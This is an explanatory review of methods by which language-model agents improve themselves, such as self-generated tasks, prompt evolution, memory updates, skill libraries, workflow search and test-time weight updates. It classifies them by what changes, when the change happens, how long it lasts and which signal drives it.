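Training a model takes tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and people have usually supplied both. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its own exercises instead. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, acts as the challenger. It tries out the tools in an environment, such as a shop's order database, and then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. A filter keeps the task only if the example solution passes the checking program and all three failure cases fail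 it. This removes many impossible tasks and many checkers that would accept anything.

Another copy of the model, the executor, attempts the remaining tasks, and the checking program scores each attempt R as 1 or 0. Training then lowers the loss

L = −Σ R · Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The outer sum runs over attempts, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave its action at step t, given everything before it. An attempt that scores 0 drops out of the sum, so the procedure amounts to fine-tuning on the successful attempts.

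The researchers generated 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts this way, then tested the executor on existing tasks in four environments. Its average success rate on a single try rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%; in airline customer service it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. When the small model instead learned from attempts by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, its average rose to 32.2%, so training on its own attempts gave a little over half the gain of training on a stronger model's. The challenger kept its original weights and could not adapt the tasks to the executor's progress.

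Socratic-SWE, a 2026 system that Zhou, Hu and colleagues describe, summarises the recurring failures and successful repairs in past coding work. It uses the summary to generate new tasks with automatic checks, then trains the model on them. The model's weights store what it learns from these tasks.

### Prompts

Prompt methods leave the weights alone and search for better instructions. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, did this at Google DeepMind with an evolutionary algorithm. Each member of its population contains two task-prompts, which tell the model how to solve a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt. The program draws two members at random and scores each on 100 training questions. It then copies the winner, changes the copy and puts it in the loser's place. In the simplest kind of change, the model receives the mutation-prompt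 M followed by the task-prompt P and writes a new task-prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation-prompts evolve too. The model rewrites them under a further instruction H, so that M′ = LLM(H + M).

Promptbreeder's best evolved prompt, little more than the word "SOLUTION", gave Google's PaLM 2-L model 83.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OPRO, a rival method from the same period, had reached 80.2% with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Fernando and colleagues took this as evidence of how sensitive models are to wording. It also means the search had found a quirk of one 2023 model, and there is no obvious reason the prompt would help another.

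Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, replaced undirected variation with written criticism. Their method borrows the structure of backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. A model answers a question using the current prompt, and a model call evaluates the answer. Another call explains how the answer should improve. The next receives the prompt, the answer and that explanation, and describes how the prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt. The researchers call the criticisms "textual gradients" by analogy, since the procedure computes no derivatives of the model and does not change its weights. In one example, the original prompt asked the model to think step by step and gave 77.8% accuracy on a reasoning task. The revised prompt, which told the model to list each item with its quantity and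 check the total, gave 91.9%.

The same procedure can revise a single answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to correct programs for hard LeetCode coding problems, and solved 36% of them, compared with 31% for Reflexion. This changed the programs but not the agent. Knowing that a system uses textual gradients is therefore not enough on its own to identify what it updates.

SePO is the closest to Promptbreeder among the 2026 systems in the survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues. It keeps an archive of candidate prompts and revises the instructions for both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that rewrites prompts.

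### Memory

A prompt is usually short enough to go into every call, whereas a memory can grow for months, so a memory method also has to decide what to keep and what to retrieve. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, divide the work into extraction and updating. After each exchange between user and assistant, a model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts facts that may be worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories already in its database. The model then chooses one of four operations:

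- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE, which Gao and colleagues also call merging, adds the new information to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", leaves the database unchanged.

If a user who once said she was vegetarian mentions that she now eats fish, the model should pick UPDATE or DELETE. If it picks ADD, the database will hold two conflicting facts, and a later request for dinner ideas may retrieve either one.

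Mem0's developers tested it on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. A judge model scored 66.9% of Mem0's answers as correct, compared with 52.9% for the memory feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Giving the model the whole conversation scored higher, at 72.9%, but was slower. Mem0 returned 95% of its answers within 1.44 seconds, against 17.12 seconds for the full conversation. The conversations averaged only 26,000 tokens and fitted easily into the model's input, so the test doesn't show how Mem0 and the full-conversation approach would compare over years of use. OpenAI's score was lower partly because most of its memories lacked dates, which left it with 21.7% on questions about time.

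Mem0 mostly stores facts about people, while VeriAgent, a 2026 system for designing computer chips, stores lessons about how to do the work. It turns circuit simulation results into memories, each pairing advice with the conditions under which it applies. According to Zhou, Hu and colleagues, a manager component inserts, refines and discards them, much as Mem0 does.

### Tools

An agent can also save a lesson as a program that it runs later. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the video game Minecraft that writes its own library of such programs, called skills.

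GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel. The system searches the library for the five most relevant skills and includes them in the prompt, and GPT-4 writes a program that may call them. The game runs the program and returns any error messages and feedback, such as how many planks are missing. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to fix. If the program succeeds within four rounds, the system stores it under a numerical representation of its description so that it can retrieve the program for similar tasks. Otherwise the agent moves on to another task.

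Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. That figure reflects the whole system, including the way it chooses tasks, so it is weak evidence of what the skill library contributes. In a more informative experiment, the researchers placed the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With its library, Voyager completed all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it completed 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds. The saved skills made the agent faster but did little to extend what it could eventually do. They also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which completed none of the 12 attempts on its own and four with Voyager's library.

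SIGA (2026) revises the material a coding model uses to operate a simulator, including the introduction to the task, the stored procedures and a set of auxiliary skills, and keeps the versions that do best in validation. Zhou, Hu and colleagues classify SIGA under tools, but note that its main experiment prevented the model from calling the skills. The measured gains must therefore have come from the other revised material.

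### Architecture

Architecture means the order of the model calls, the checks between them, the rule for stopping and the division of work among agents. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed searching for all of this at once by having a model write agents as code. A programming language can express any arrangement of prompts, tools and control flow, so in principle the search could discover any agent.

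The Meta Agent Search algorithm starts with an archive of known designs, such as one that generates several answers and takes the most common. A "meta agent" reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code for it. It then reviews the design twice for novelty. The program tests the new agent on validation problems, gives the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate" and lists two other systems that follow it.

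The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test, and by 14.4 points on MGSM, a multilingual math test. On a set of visual puzzles, the winning design combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12 without yet producing high scores. An archive that kept only the current best agent might have lost them. In that experiment, GPT-4 wrote the designs and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them. The meta agent itself never changed, whereas the later Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code.

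Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *AFlow* that ADAS searches inefficiently because it keeps past designs in one long list, where details about what worked get lost. AFlow stores designs in a tree in which each point is a complete workflow, meaning a fixed sequence of model calls and the code that connects them. To narrow the search, the researchers fixed the model and its settings and varied only the prompts and the connecting code. They also supplied ready-made building blocks for common steps such as reviewing an answer or running tests.

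1. Selection. The program picks a workflow to modify from the best ones so far and the blank template it started with.
2. Expansion. A model reads that workflow, its mistakes and a record of earlier changes to it, then edits a prompt or the code.
3. Evaluation. The program runs the new workflow several times on validation problems. These are problems on which the blank template's score varied most between runs.
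4. Backpropagation. The program records in the tree whether the edit helped, so that later edits to the same workflow can take account of it.

The first step picks workflow i with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, s_max is the best score, and α controls how strongly scores affect selection. With λ set to 0.2, the program spreads a fifth of the probability evenly over all the candidates, so a weaker workflow can still be selected in case it leads to a better one.

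Across six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering, AFlow's workflows outperformed hand-designed methods by 5.7% on average and earlier automated ones by 19.5%. A search like this needs a numerical score for every candidate workflow. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), other researchers paid about 44 US dollars to run AFlow with a limit of 20 rounds. The search produced a Python script and its prompts.

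More recent work applies similar searches to other parts of an agent. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses tree search to improve packages of skills, and it searches for a package's structure and refines its content in separate steps. Other 2026 systems repair existing control code instead of designing whole workflows. For example, Self-Harness groups an agent's recurring failures, proposes a small change for each group and tests whether the change breaks anything that used to work.

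Another 2026 system, AHE, shows why someone might put a lesson in control code. One of its changes records where an agent has saved its finished work and blocks later commands that would delete that work. Zhou, Hu and colleagues note that a stored lesson helps only if the agent retrieves it and follows it, while a check in the control code runs every time the situation arises. This can also be a drawback, because a rule that always started the database would fail every time on a project whose tests start their own.

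### Ren's two targets and Zhou's three

Ren and colleagues first separate the model from the scaffold, then divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They consider weight changes slower but more stable, and scaffold changes faster and easier to reverse. Training costs more, but the cost spreads over all the model's later work.

Scaffold changes are usually quick, and weight changes are usually slow and lasting, but there are exceptions to both. A scaffold change is quick to apply but can be slow to find, because methods such as Promptbreeder and AFlow test many candidates before choosing one. Weight changes can also be quick and temporary. In Test-Time Self-Improvement, which Gao and colleagues describe, a model trains briefly on one example it generated for a difficult case, then returns to its previous weights.

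Reversing a change depends largely on what the system has kept. An engineer with a saved copy of the old weights can easily restore it, but removing one bad lesson without losing everything else the model has learned since is harder. Scaffolds make such selective removal easier, but not automatic. When Mem0 deletes a memory, the old fact is gone unless someone has a backup. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

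Errors can also spread through a scaffold. Zhou, Hu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which faulty skills influenced the writing of later ones, so deleting the original skill did not remove its faults from the later ones. Removing them all would require a record of which skills came from which. Ren and colleagues list problems specific to scaffolds, including poisoned memories and tools whose behaviour has drifted.

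Zhou, Hu and colleagues describe three levels of depth, from assets through architecture to the model, which in effect split the scaffold into assets and architecture. This matters in practice because an asset, such as a saved skill, can often be replaced on its own, while a change to the control code may affect every task.

Of the 108 coding-agent methods collected, 51 mainly change assets, 43 architecture and 14 the model. Eight of the 25 methods from 2025 mainly change weights, but only six of the 75 from 2026 do. The collection is curated and the counts measure research activity, so they do not show that changing the scaffold works better than changing the weights. One plausible reason for the shift is that anyone who can call a commercial model can edit the scaffold around it, whereas changing its weights requires access the provider may not offer.

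The table shows where each survey puts the same change.

| What changes | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Zhou, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Foundation model | Model |
| Prompt | Context | Scaffold: prompt | Assets: context |
| Memory | Context | Scaffold: memory | Assets: memory |
| Saved procedure, or "skill" | Tools or memory, depending on the method | Wherever the agent stores it | Assets: skills |
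| Callable program | Tools | Scaffold: tools | Assets: tools |
| Control code, order of steps, division of work | Architecture | Scaffold: control logic | Architecture |

The term "context" causes the most confusion, because Zhou, Hu and colleagues use it for prompts and the rules for selecting or compressing the model's input, but not for memory. "Skill" is nearly as confusing. Ren and colleagues define a skill as any change that the agent has saved for reuse, so a skill can be a tool, a note in memory or even a set of weights.

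### Where the categories leak

Gao and colleagues discuss both Reflexion and Self-Refine under the heading "Models", although neither changes any weights. Reflexion stores written comments on failed attempts, and Self-Refine only revises a draft. They appear there because the heading has a subdivision called "experience" for agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. That subdivision sorts agents by the source of their lessons, but the heading is supposed to identify the part of the agent that changes. The same subdivision includes SICA, an agent that edits its own code and tools. Zhou, Hu and colleagues put Reflexion under memory and SICA under architecture, and exclude Self-Refine, which fits the mechanisms better.

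TextGrad appears in even more categories. Gao and colleagues mention it in their discussions of models, prompts and architecture, and their summary table also lists it as improving the use and selection of tools. This is partly because textual criticism can be used to revise almost anything written in text. The table also marks Voyager as changing its multi-agent architecture. Voyager uses several GPT-4 calls with different roles, but the arrangement of these calls stays fixed during a run while its library grows. A mark in the table may therefore mean that a method has a component, or could change it, and not that it does so in a given experiment.

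Gao and colleagues say that "prompt optimization" and "memory evolution" are mostly interchangeable terms, since both concern the text a model reads. This is true within a single call, where the model receives one block of text and a remembered fact works just like an instruction. It is less true of the stored system, where prompts and memories present different problems to someone repairing an agent. A memory may contain thousands of entries, of which ten reach the model at a time, so the system can retrieve the wrong one. A fixed prompt avoids that failure, but every added line takes up space in every call.

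### A procedure for assigning a target

The most reliable way to identify what a method changes is to ignore its name and list the files or parameters that differ after the update.

1. Save a copy of the whole agent before the update: the weights of every model it uses, its prompts, its memory database, its tools and its control code.
2. Save another copy afterwards and list every difference.
3. Cross out the product of the task, such as a repaired program or a finished answer, and any temporary files that the agent will not use again.
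4. Assign each remaining difference by what it does the next time the agent runs. Text that goes into every call is prompt, text that the agent retrieves when relevant is memory, a program that the model can call is a tool, and code that decides what happens next is architecture. Changed numbers inside a network are weights.
5. If several parts differ, record all of them. To find out which one matters, restore the old version of each part in turn and test the agent again.

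The Self-Challenging Agent changes only the executor's weights. Promptbreeder changes prompts, Mem0 changes database entries, and Voyager adds new programs to its library. AFlow changes both a script and prompts, so it has two targets. Self-Refine changes only its draft, which does not count as a change to the agent.

The procedure sometimes classifies a system differently from a survey's headings. ToolGen, which Gao and colleagues list under tools, represents each tool as a new token in the model's vocabulary, so the model chooses a tool as part of predicting the next token. The model learns those tokens through training, so the comparison would show changed weights. Memory-R1 trains a separate model to decide which memories to add, update or delete. Its list would include that model's weights as well as the memories, which is why the first step covers every model in the system, not just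 the one that answers the user.

People who rent a model from a provider usually cannot inspect its weights, so they have to rely on the provider to say whether the model has changed. They can check the prompts, memory, tools and architecture themselves by comparing copies made at different times, but what they find depends on when they make the copies. Reflexion's comments will show up in a copy made between two attempts at the same problem, but not in one made between problems if the scaffold has already cleared them.

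## Identifying when the change happens and how long it lasts

A record of what changed in an agent is incomplete unless it includes what triggered the change and how long it lasted. Some methods adjust a model's weights for a single question and restore the old ones as soon as the model has answered, so two copies of an agent made an hour apart may be identical even though the agent retrained its model several times in between. Gao and colleagues sort methods by what triggers the change, while Chen, Wang and Qu pay more attention to how long it lasts.

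### During a task or between tasks

In machine learning, "test time" is the period when people use a model rather than train it. Gao and colleagues distinguish intra-test-time change, which happens while the agent is working on a task, from inter-test-time change, which happens between tasks. With intra-test-time methods, the agent learns from what it encounters during a task in order to solve that task. With inter-test-time methods, it learns from finished tasks in order to improve its average performance on later ones. Inter-test-time methods can also use far more computation, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

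Either kind of change can use in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which makes six combinations.

| Learning method | During a task | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | AdaPlanner rewrites its plan when a result contradicts its prediction | Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from past work and adds them to the context of later tasks |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Test-Time Self-Improvement trains on an example resembling a hard question, then answers the question | STaR trains on those of its own chains of reasoning that reached the right answer |
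| Reinforcement learning | LADDER's test-time step practises on easier versions of one problem | WebRL trains a web-browsing agent on a curriculum built from its failures |

AdaPlanner adapts its plan during a single task. It splits the task into sub-goals and predicts what the environment will return at each one. If the result fits the prediction, the agent extracts the information it needs and continues. If not, it revises the whole plan and resumes from an intermediate point instead of starting again.

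The between-tasks column is broad enough to include both an agent that saves a routine after each job and a model that goes through a long training run before anyone uses it. None of the rows suits an agent that rewrites its own control code. Gao and colleagues list two such agents, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, under in-context learning, although the same table gives their codebase as the part that changes.

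Timing also affects how much evidence supports a change. Zhou, Hu and colleagues point out that an early change can use fresh feedback but may generalise from too little of it, while waiting allows broader checks but delays any benefit. The coding agent that learned to start the database before testing drew its rule from one failure. If it had waited for three more projects, it would have encountered the one whose tests start their own database.

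### Weight changes that last for one question

In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied a four-step method called Test-Time Self-Improvement to a small Qwen model, which had to answer questions by choosing a software function and filling in its arguments.

1. The program scores the available functions by how probable the model finds each one, rescales the scores to add up to 1, and subtracts the second-highest from the highest: u = p₁ − p₂. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give a gap of 0.30. In the main setting, any gap below 0.95 marks the question as uncertain.
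2. For an uncertain question, the model writes one similar question with an answer. It does not see the correct answer to the original.
3. A short round of fine-tuning on that example adjusts a small set of added weights.
4. The adjusted model answers the original question, and the program restores the old weights.

Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy reached 61.1% when a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the practice examples, so the small model's own examples gave most of the same gain. On one benchmark, SealTool, the method scored 72.4% by adapting only to the 190 of 294 questions that the program marked as uncertain. Adapting to all 294 raised the score by one point.

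Ordinary fine-tuning on SealTool's roughly 13,000 training examples scored 70.2%, and Acikgoz and colleagues stress that their method used 68 times fewer examples. The comparison leaves out that each of the 190 examples needed its own training run, and that none of those runs helped with the next question. The conventionally trained model needed one longer run and could then answer any number of questions.

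*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) combines a lasting change with a temporary one. Models wrote easier versions of integrals they could not solve, then easier versions of those, and trained on these variants by reinforcement learning. A program checked each answer numerically. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced about 5,000 variants from ten training problems. After training on them, it solved 82% of 100 new problems, up from 1%. Training on the ten original problems alone never raised its score above 3%.

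They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The model's score on the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%. The training happened before the exam, and the resulting changes stayed in the model's weights.

The temporary part, called Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, came afterwards. For each question the model still got wrong, it generated about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps. The program then restored the earlier weights before the next question. The score rose to 90%, which on a 20-question test means three or four more correct answers. The scoring was generous, since a question counted as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point in the 100 steps.

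The temporary change at test time worked only on top of the lasting change from earlier training. When Simonds and Yoshiyama applied the test-time step to the model without that training, it solved none of the additional questions. Gao and colleagues discuss LADDER as an intra-test-time method, which describes the temporary change, but their summary table lists it as updating before test time, which describes the lasting one.

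Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) took single-problem training further in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains a large open model on one scientific or engineering problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, which costs about $500. One run produced a GPU program that finished in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, E[R], because people will go on using the trained model. TTT-Discover raises

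log E[exp(βR)]

where a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one model always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the better average, 0.6 against 0.1. With β = 10, though, the formula gives it 6.0 and the erratic model about 7.7. Anyone looking for a single record-breaking solution should prefer the erratic model, since only its best attempt matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the trained model merely a means to that solution. What lasts is the product, and the agent can be thrown away. A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, which avoids the cost of adapting the much larger one that writes the solutions.

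### A weight change that can stay

Gao and colleagues put SEAL in the same cell as Test-Time Self-Improvement, but its updates need not disappear. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, designed it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning on the self-edit SE turns the weights θ into new weights:

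θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. It tries several for the same material, tests the updated model that each one produces, and trains the original model to write self-edits more like the successful ones. The reward therefore depends on how well the updated model performs, not on how good the self-edit looks. Testing is slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit.

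In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to learn a passage and then answer questions about it without seeing the text. The table shows the model's accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before outer-loop training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
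| The passage and the model's own notes, after outer-loop training | 47.0% |

Two rounds of outer-loop training, each on 50 passages, brought the small model's notes up to the level of GPT-4.1's. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit selected training settings and ways of varying the examples. After outer-loop training, 72.5% of self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The researchers had picked the eight puzzles in this test because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

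Zweiger and colleagues describe SEAL's weight updates as persistent, but most of SEAL's results come from updates tested in isolation. In a separate test of persistence, they had the model absorb one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the model absorbed new ones, though it did not collapse.

### Chen's ordering by persistence

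Chen, Wang and Qu instead distinguish improvement during deployment, when the system is in use, from improvement in a dedicated training phase. Agent Workflow Memory and STaR share a column in Gao's grid but belong to different categories here, because Agent Workflow Memory improves during deployment and STaR improves during training.

The surveys order changes made during deployment by how long they last. A revised answer is lost when the episode ends, a test-time weight update lasts for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. The surveys also use this ordering to compare risks. A mistake in one answer disappears with it, and engineers can roll back a bad weight update, but a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread to other agents.

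The middle of the ordering is the least reliable. Test-Time Self-Improvement and LADDER's test-time step keep their updates for one question, which is shorter than most sessions, while a SEAL update can outlast the session. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that test-time training falls on both sides of their boundary between deployment and training. Some of the newer methods they cite give a model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves what it has recently read into its long-term weights. They expect the two categories to give way to a range of timescales.

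### Whether a temporary change counts

By Gao and colleagues' definition, a self-evolving agent must aim to improve its future performance, and their criteria require "a persistent, policy-changing effect". Yet they describe intra-test-time change, one of the survey's two categories of timing, as focused on the current problem instead of future tasks. AdaPlanner's revised plan is useless once the task is done, and Test-Time Self-Improvement is designed to erase what the agent learned. Taken literally, the definition excludes much of this category.

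They anticipate the difficulty and explain that they set no "rigid exclusion threshold" because the field is young. They include everything from "proto-evolution", such as prompting a model with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses and reconfigures itself without human help.

This policy is sensible for deciding what to include in a survey, but it does not resolve the conflict, which is about how long changes last, because the scale measures only autonomy. Test-Time Self-Improvement is fairly autonomous, since it selects the questions to study, writes its own exercises and trains on them, but it retains nothing. STaR runs on a schedule that engineers set, yet its changes last.

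One could keep the definition by reading "persistent" loosely. Zhou, Hu and colleagues explicitly do something similar by counting an update that the agent reuses later in the same task. Reflexion then qualifies, since its comments guide further attempts at the same problem. Test-Time Self-Improvement uses its update for only one answer, and if "persistent" covered that too, the criterion would exclude very little.

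Other surveys use the strict reading. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers only scaffold changes, requires the system to store an accepted revision and load it in a later run. It does not count a log that grows under fixed rules as a revision, however long the system keeps it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of agents in financial markets, does not treat reflection within a single decision episode as self-evolution.

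The strict rule is clearer, but it depends on where a task or run ends. A coding agent might spend a month on one project, which its developers could describe as one long task or as hundreds of short ones. A lesson that it keeps for the month and then deletes would be temporary if the project counts as one task, but persistent if it counts as hundreds.

### Recording trigger and duration separately

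Much of the trouble comes from using "when" to mean both when a change happens and how long it lasts. Four systems show that a change triggered during a task is not necessarily temporary.

| System | What triggers the change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Self-Improvement | A question the model is unsure about | One answer |
| Reflexion | A failed attempt at a problem | Until the scaffold clears the comments, normally when work on the problem ends |
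| SEAL, with updates applied in sequence | A new passage | Indefinitely, though later updates erode it |
| LADDER, without its test-time step | A training phase before use | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |

The top three systems in the table all change while working, but their changes last anywhere from one answer to indefinitely. SEAL and LADDER have different triggers and similar durations. Under a persistence rule, whether a system counts as self-evolving therefore depends on how long its changes last, shown in the last column. The trigger affects other things, such as how much evidence the system had and whether anyone had time to check the change before it took effect.

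Surveys use "persistent" to mean different things, so naming the event that ends a change, such as "until the program restores the weights" or "until a user deletes the file", describes its duration more clearly. An engineer can check such a description by copying the agent during the task, after it and several tasks later.

These copies show how long the system stores a change, but the benefit may fade sooner, as it did for ReasoningBank's stored lessons when the work changed. A benefit can also appear late. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long streams of connected tasks and compares each with a frozen version that cannot update itself. In one setting, an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash led its frozen version by 1.23 points over the whole stream but by 13.27 points on the final test questions. The analysis does not establish which update produced the later gain.

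## Identifying the signal that drives the change

The update signal is the information that drives a change in an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu consider its reliability the main limit on how far an agent can improve. For example, suppose two coding agents both save the note "start the database before testing". One saved it after the tests passed with the database running, and the other saved it because its model reviewed the work and rated the note useful. The update target, trigger and duration are the same, but only the first agent has evidence from outside the model that the note helps.

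### Gao's families and Ren's sources

Gao and colleagues divide methods into three families. In the reward-based family, an agent makes an attempt and receives a judgement of it, either as a number or as textual feedback, like the comments Reflexion stores. The reward may be external, such as a test result, or internal, such as the model's confidence in its answer. The family also includes implicit rewards, signals that nobody labelled as rewards but that a model can still learn from.

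In the imitation family, the agent copies a complete successful example, usually one of its own past successes or another agent's. This tends to take fewer attempts than learning from scores, because the agent doesn't have to work out which of its steps were good. Imitation works badly where good examples are scarce. In population-based methods, versions of an agent compete. Gao and colleagues also count self-play as population-based, even when a single model plays both sides.

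The families overlap because population-based methods need a score to compare versions, and imitation methods need a way to choose which examples to copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is population-based but selects versions partly by their scores on coding benchmarks, which are external rewards.

Ren and colleagues instead ask where the signal comes from. For changes to a model's weights, they distinguish three sources:

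- Self-generated demonstrations: the model writes its own training examples, such as questions with worked solutions, and a filter may remove the bad ones.
- Self-evaluation: the model, or another evaluator inside the system, judges candidate answers. It may grade them against written criteria, measure how far several answers agree, or criticise an answer and revise it.
- Experience from an environment: the agent acts, and the results provide the signal. The environment may be real, like a website, or a simulation that another model has learned.

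Imitation roughly corresponds to self-generated demonstrations. Reward-based methods fall under self-evaluation if the reward is internal and under experience if it is external. Population-based methods have no counterpart because Ren's scheme for weight changes doesn't classify methods by how many versions of the agent exist. The table compares five methods. Its Ren classifications for STaR and Self-Rewarding Language Models are inferred from the survey's definitions.

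| Method | Gao's family | Ren's source | What makes an attempt count as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Imitation | Demonstrations | Its answer matches a known answer |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Reward-based, internal | Self-evaluation | The same model gives it a high grade |
| Absolute Zero | Population-based, self-play | Experience | Running the code confirms the answer |
| LADDER | Reward-based, external | Demonstrations | A program checks the integral numerically |
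| Training on majority votes | Reward-based, but see below | Self-evaluation | Most of the model's own answers agree with it |

Surveys are inconsistent about whether majority voting is an internal or external signal. Gao and colleagues describe it as an external reward in their text, but their summary table marks the same three voting methods as internal. Ren and colleagues treat it as internal, which makes more sense because every vote comes from the model being trained. Gao's table also lists STaR's feedback as internal, although STaR compares the model's answers with an answer key.

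The last column is therefore the most useful for recording a real system. It shows what would have made the system reject an attempt.

### STaR: keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that reached the known answer. The method started with a small set of worked examples, typically ten, and thousands of questions with answers but no reasoning. When the model needed the answer as a hint, the training data included its successful reasoning but not the hint. Each newly trained model wrote the reasoning for the next round, but fine-tuning always restarted from the original weights to reduce overfitting. The rounds continued until accuracy stopped rising.

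Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it couldn't already answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The same model scored 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On school mathematics problems, the hints made little difference, but STaR still scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

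Although Gao and colleagues classify STaR as imitation, Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which such training moves the weights is

Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, rᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a question, rᵢ the model's reasoning, ŷᵢ its answer and yᵢ the correct answer. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts contribute nothing, as in the training of the Self-Challenging Agent.

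This signal checks only whether the final answer is correct. In addition problems, a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum, so the check catches it. A CommonsenseQA question has five choices, so a guess is right about 20% of the time, and some bad reasoning passes the check. When the researchers made the model's sampling more random to collect more correct answers, they also got more faulty reasoning, and the written working for addition problems became nonsense. Later methods try to prevent this by scoring the steps as well as the result.

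STaR also depends on the starting model having some ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model that grades itself

Many requests have no answer key. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own responses instead. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the example grades itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as people had. The loop then ran as follows:

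1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each.
3. The same model grades every response from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the highest-graded response with the lowest and discards the pair if their grades are equal.
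5. Training makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The resulting model repeats the loop.

The researchers trained two more versions this way. With GPT-4 as the judge, the second version beat the first on 55.5% of test requests and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at grading. A better grader can select better training data for the next round, although the researchers expect the effect to level off in practice.

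The gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

The loop relied on more outside input than its name suggests. The grader had learned from human rankings, a fixed model wrote the requests, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared saved versions during training to help decide when to stop.

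### Self-play without human-written tasks

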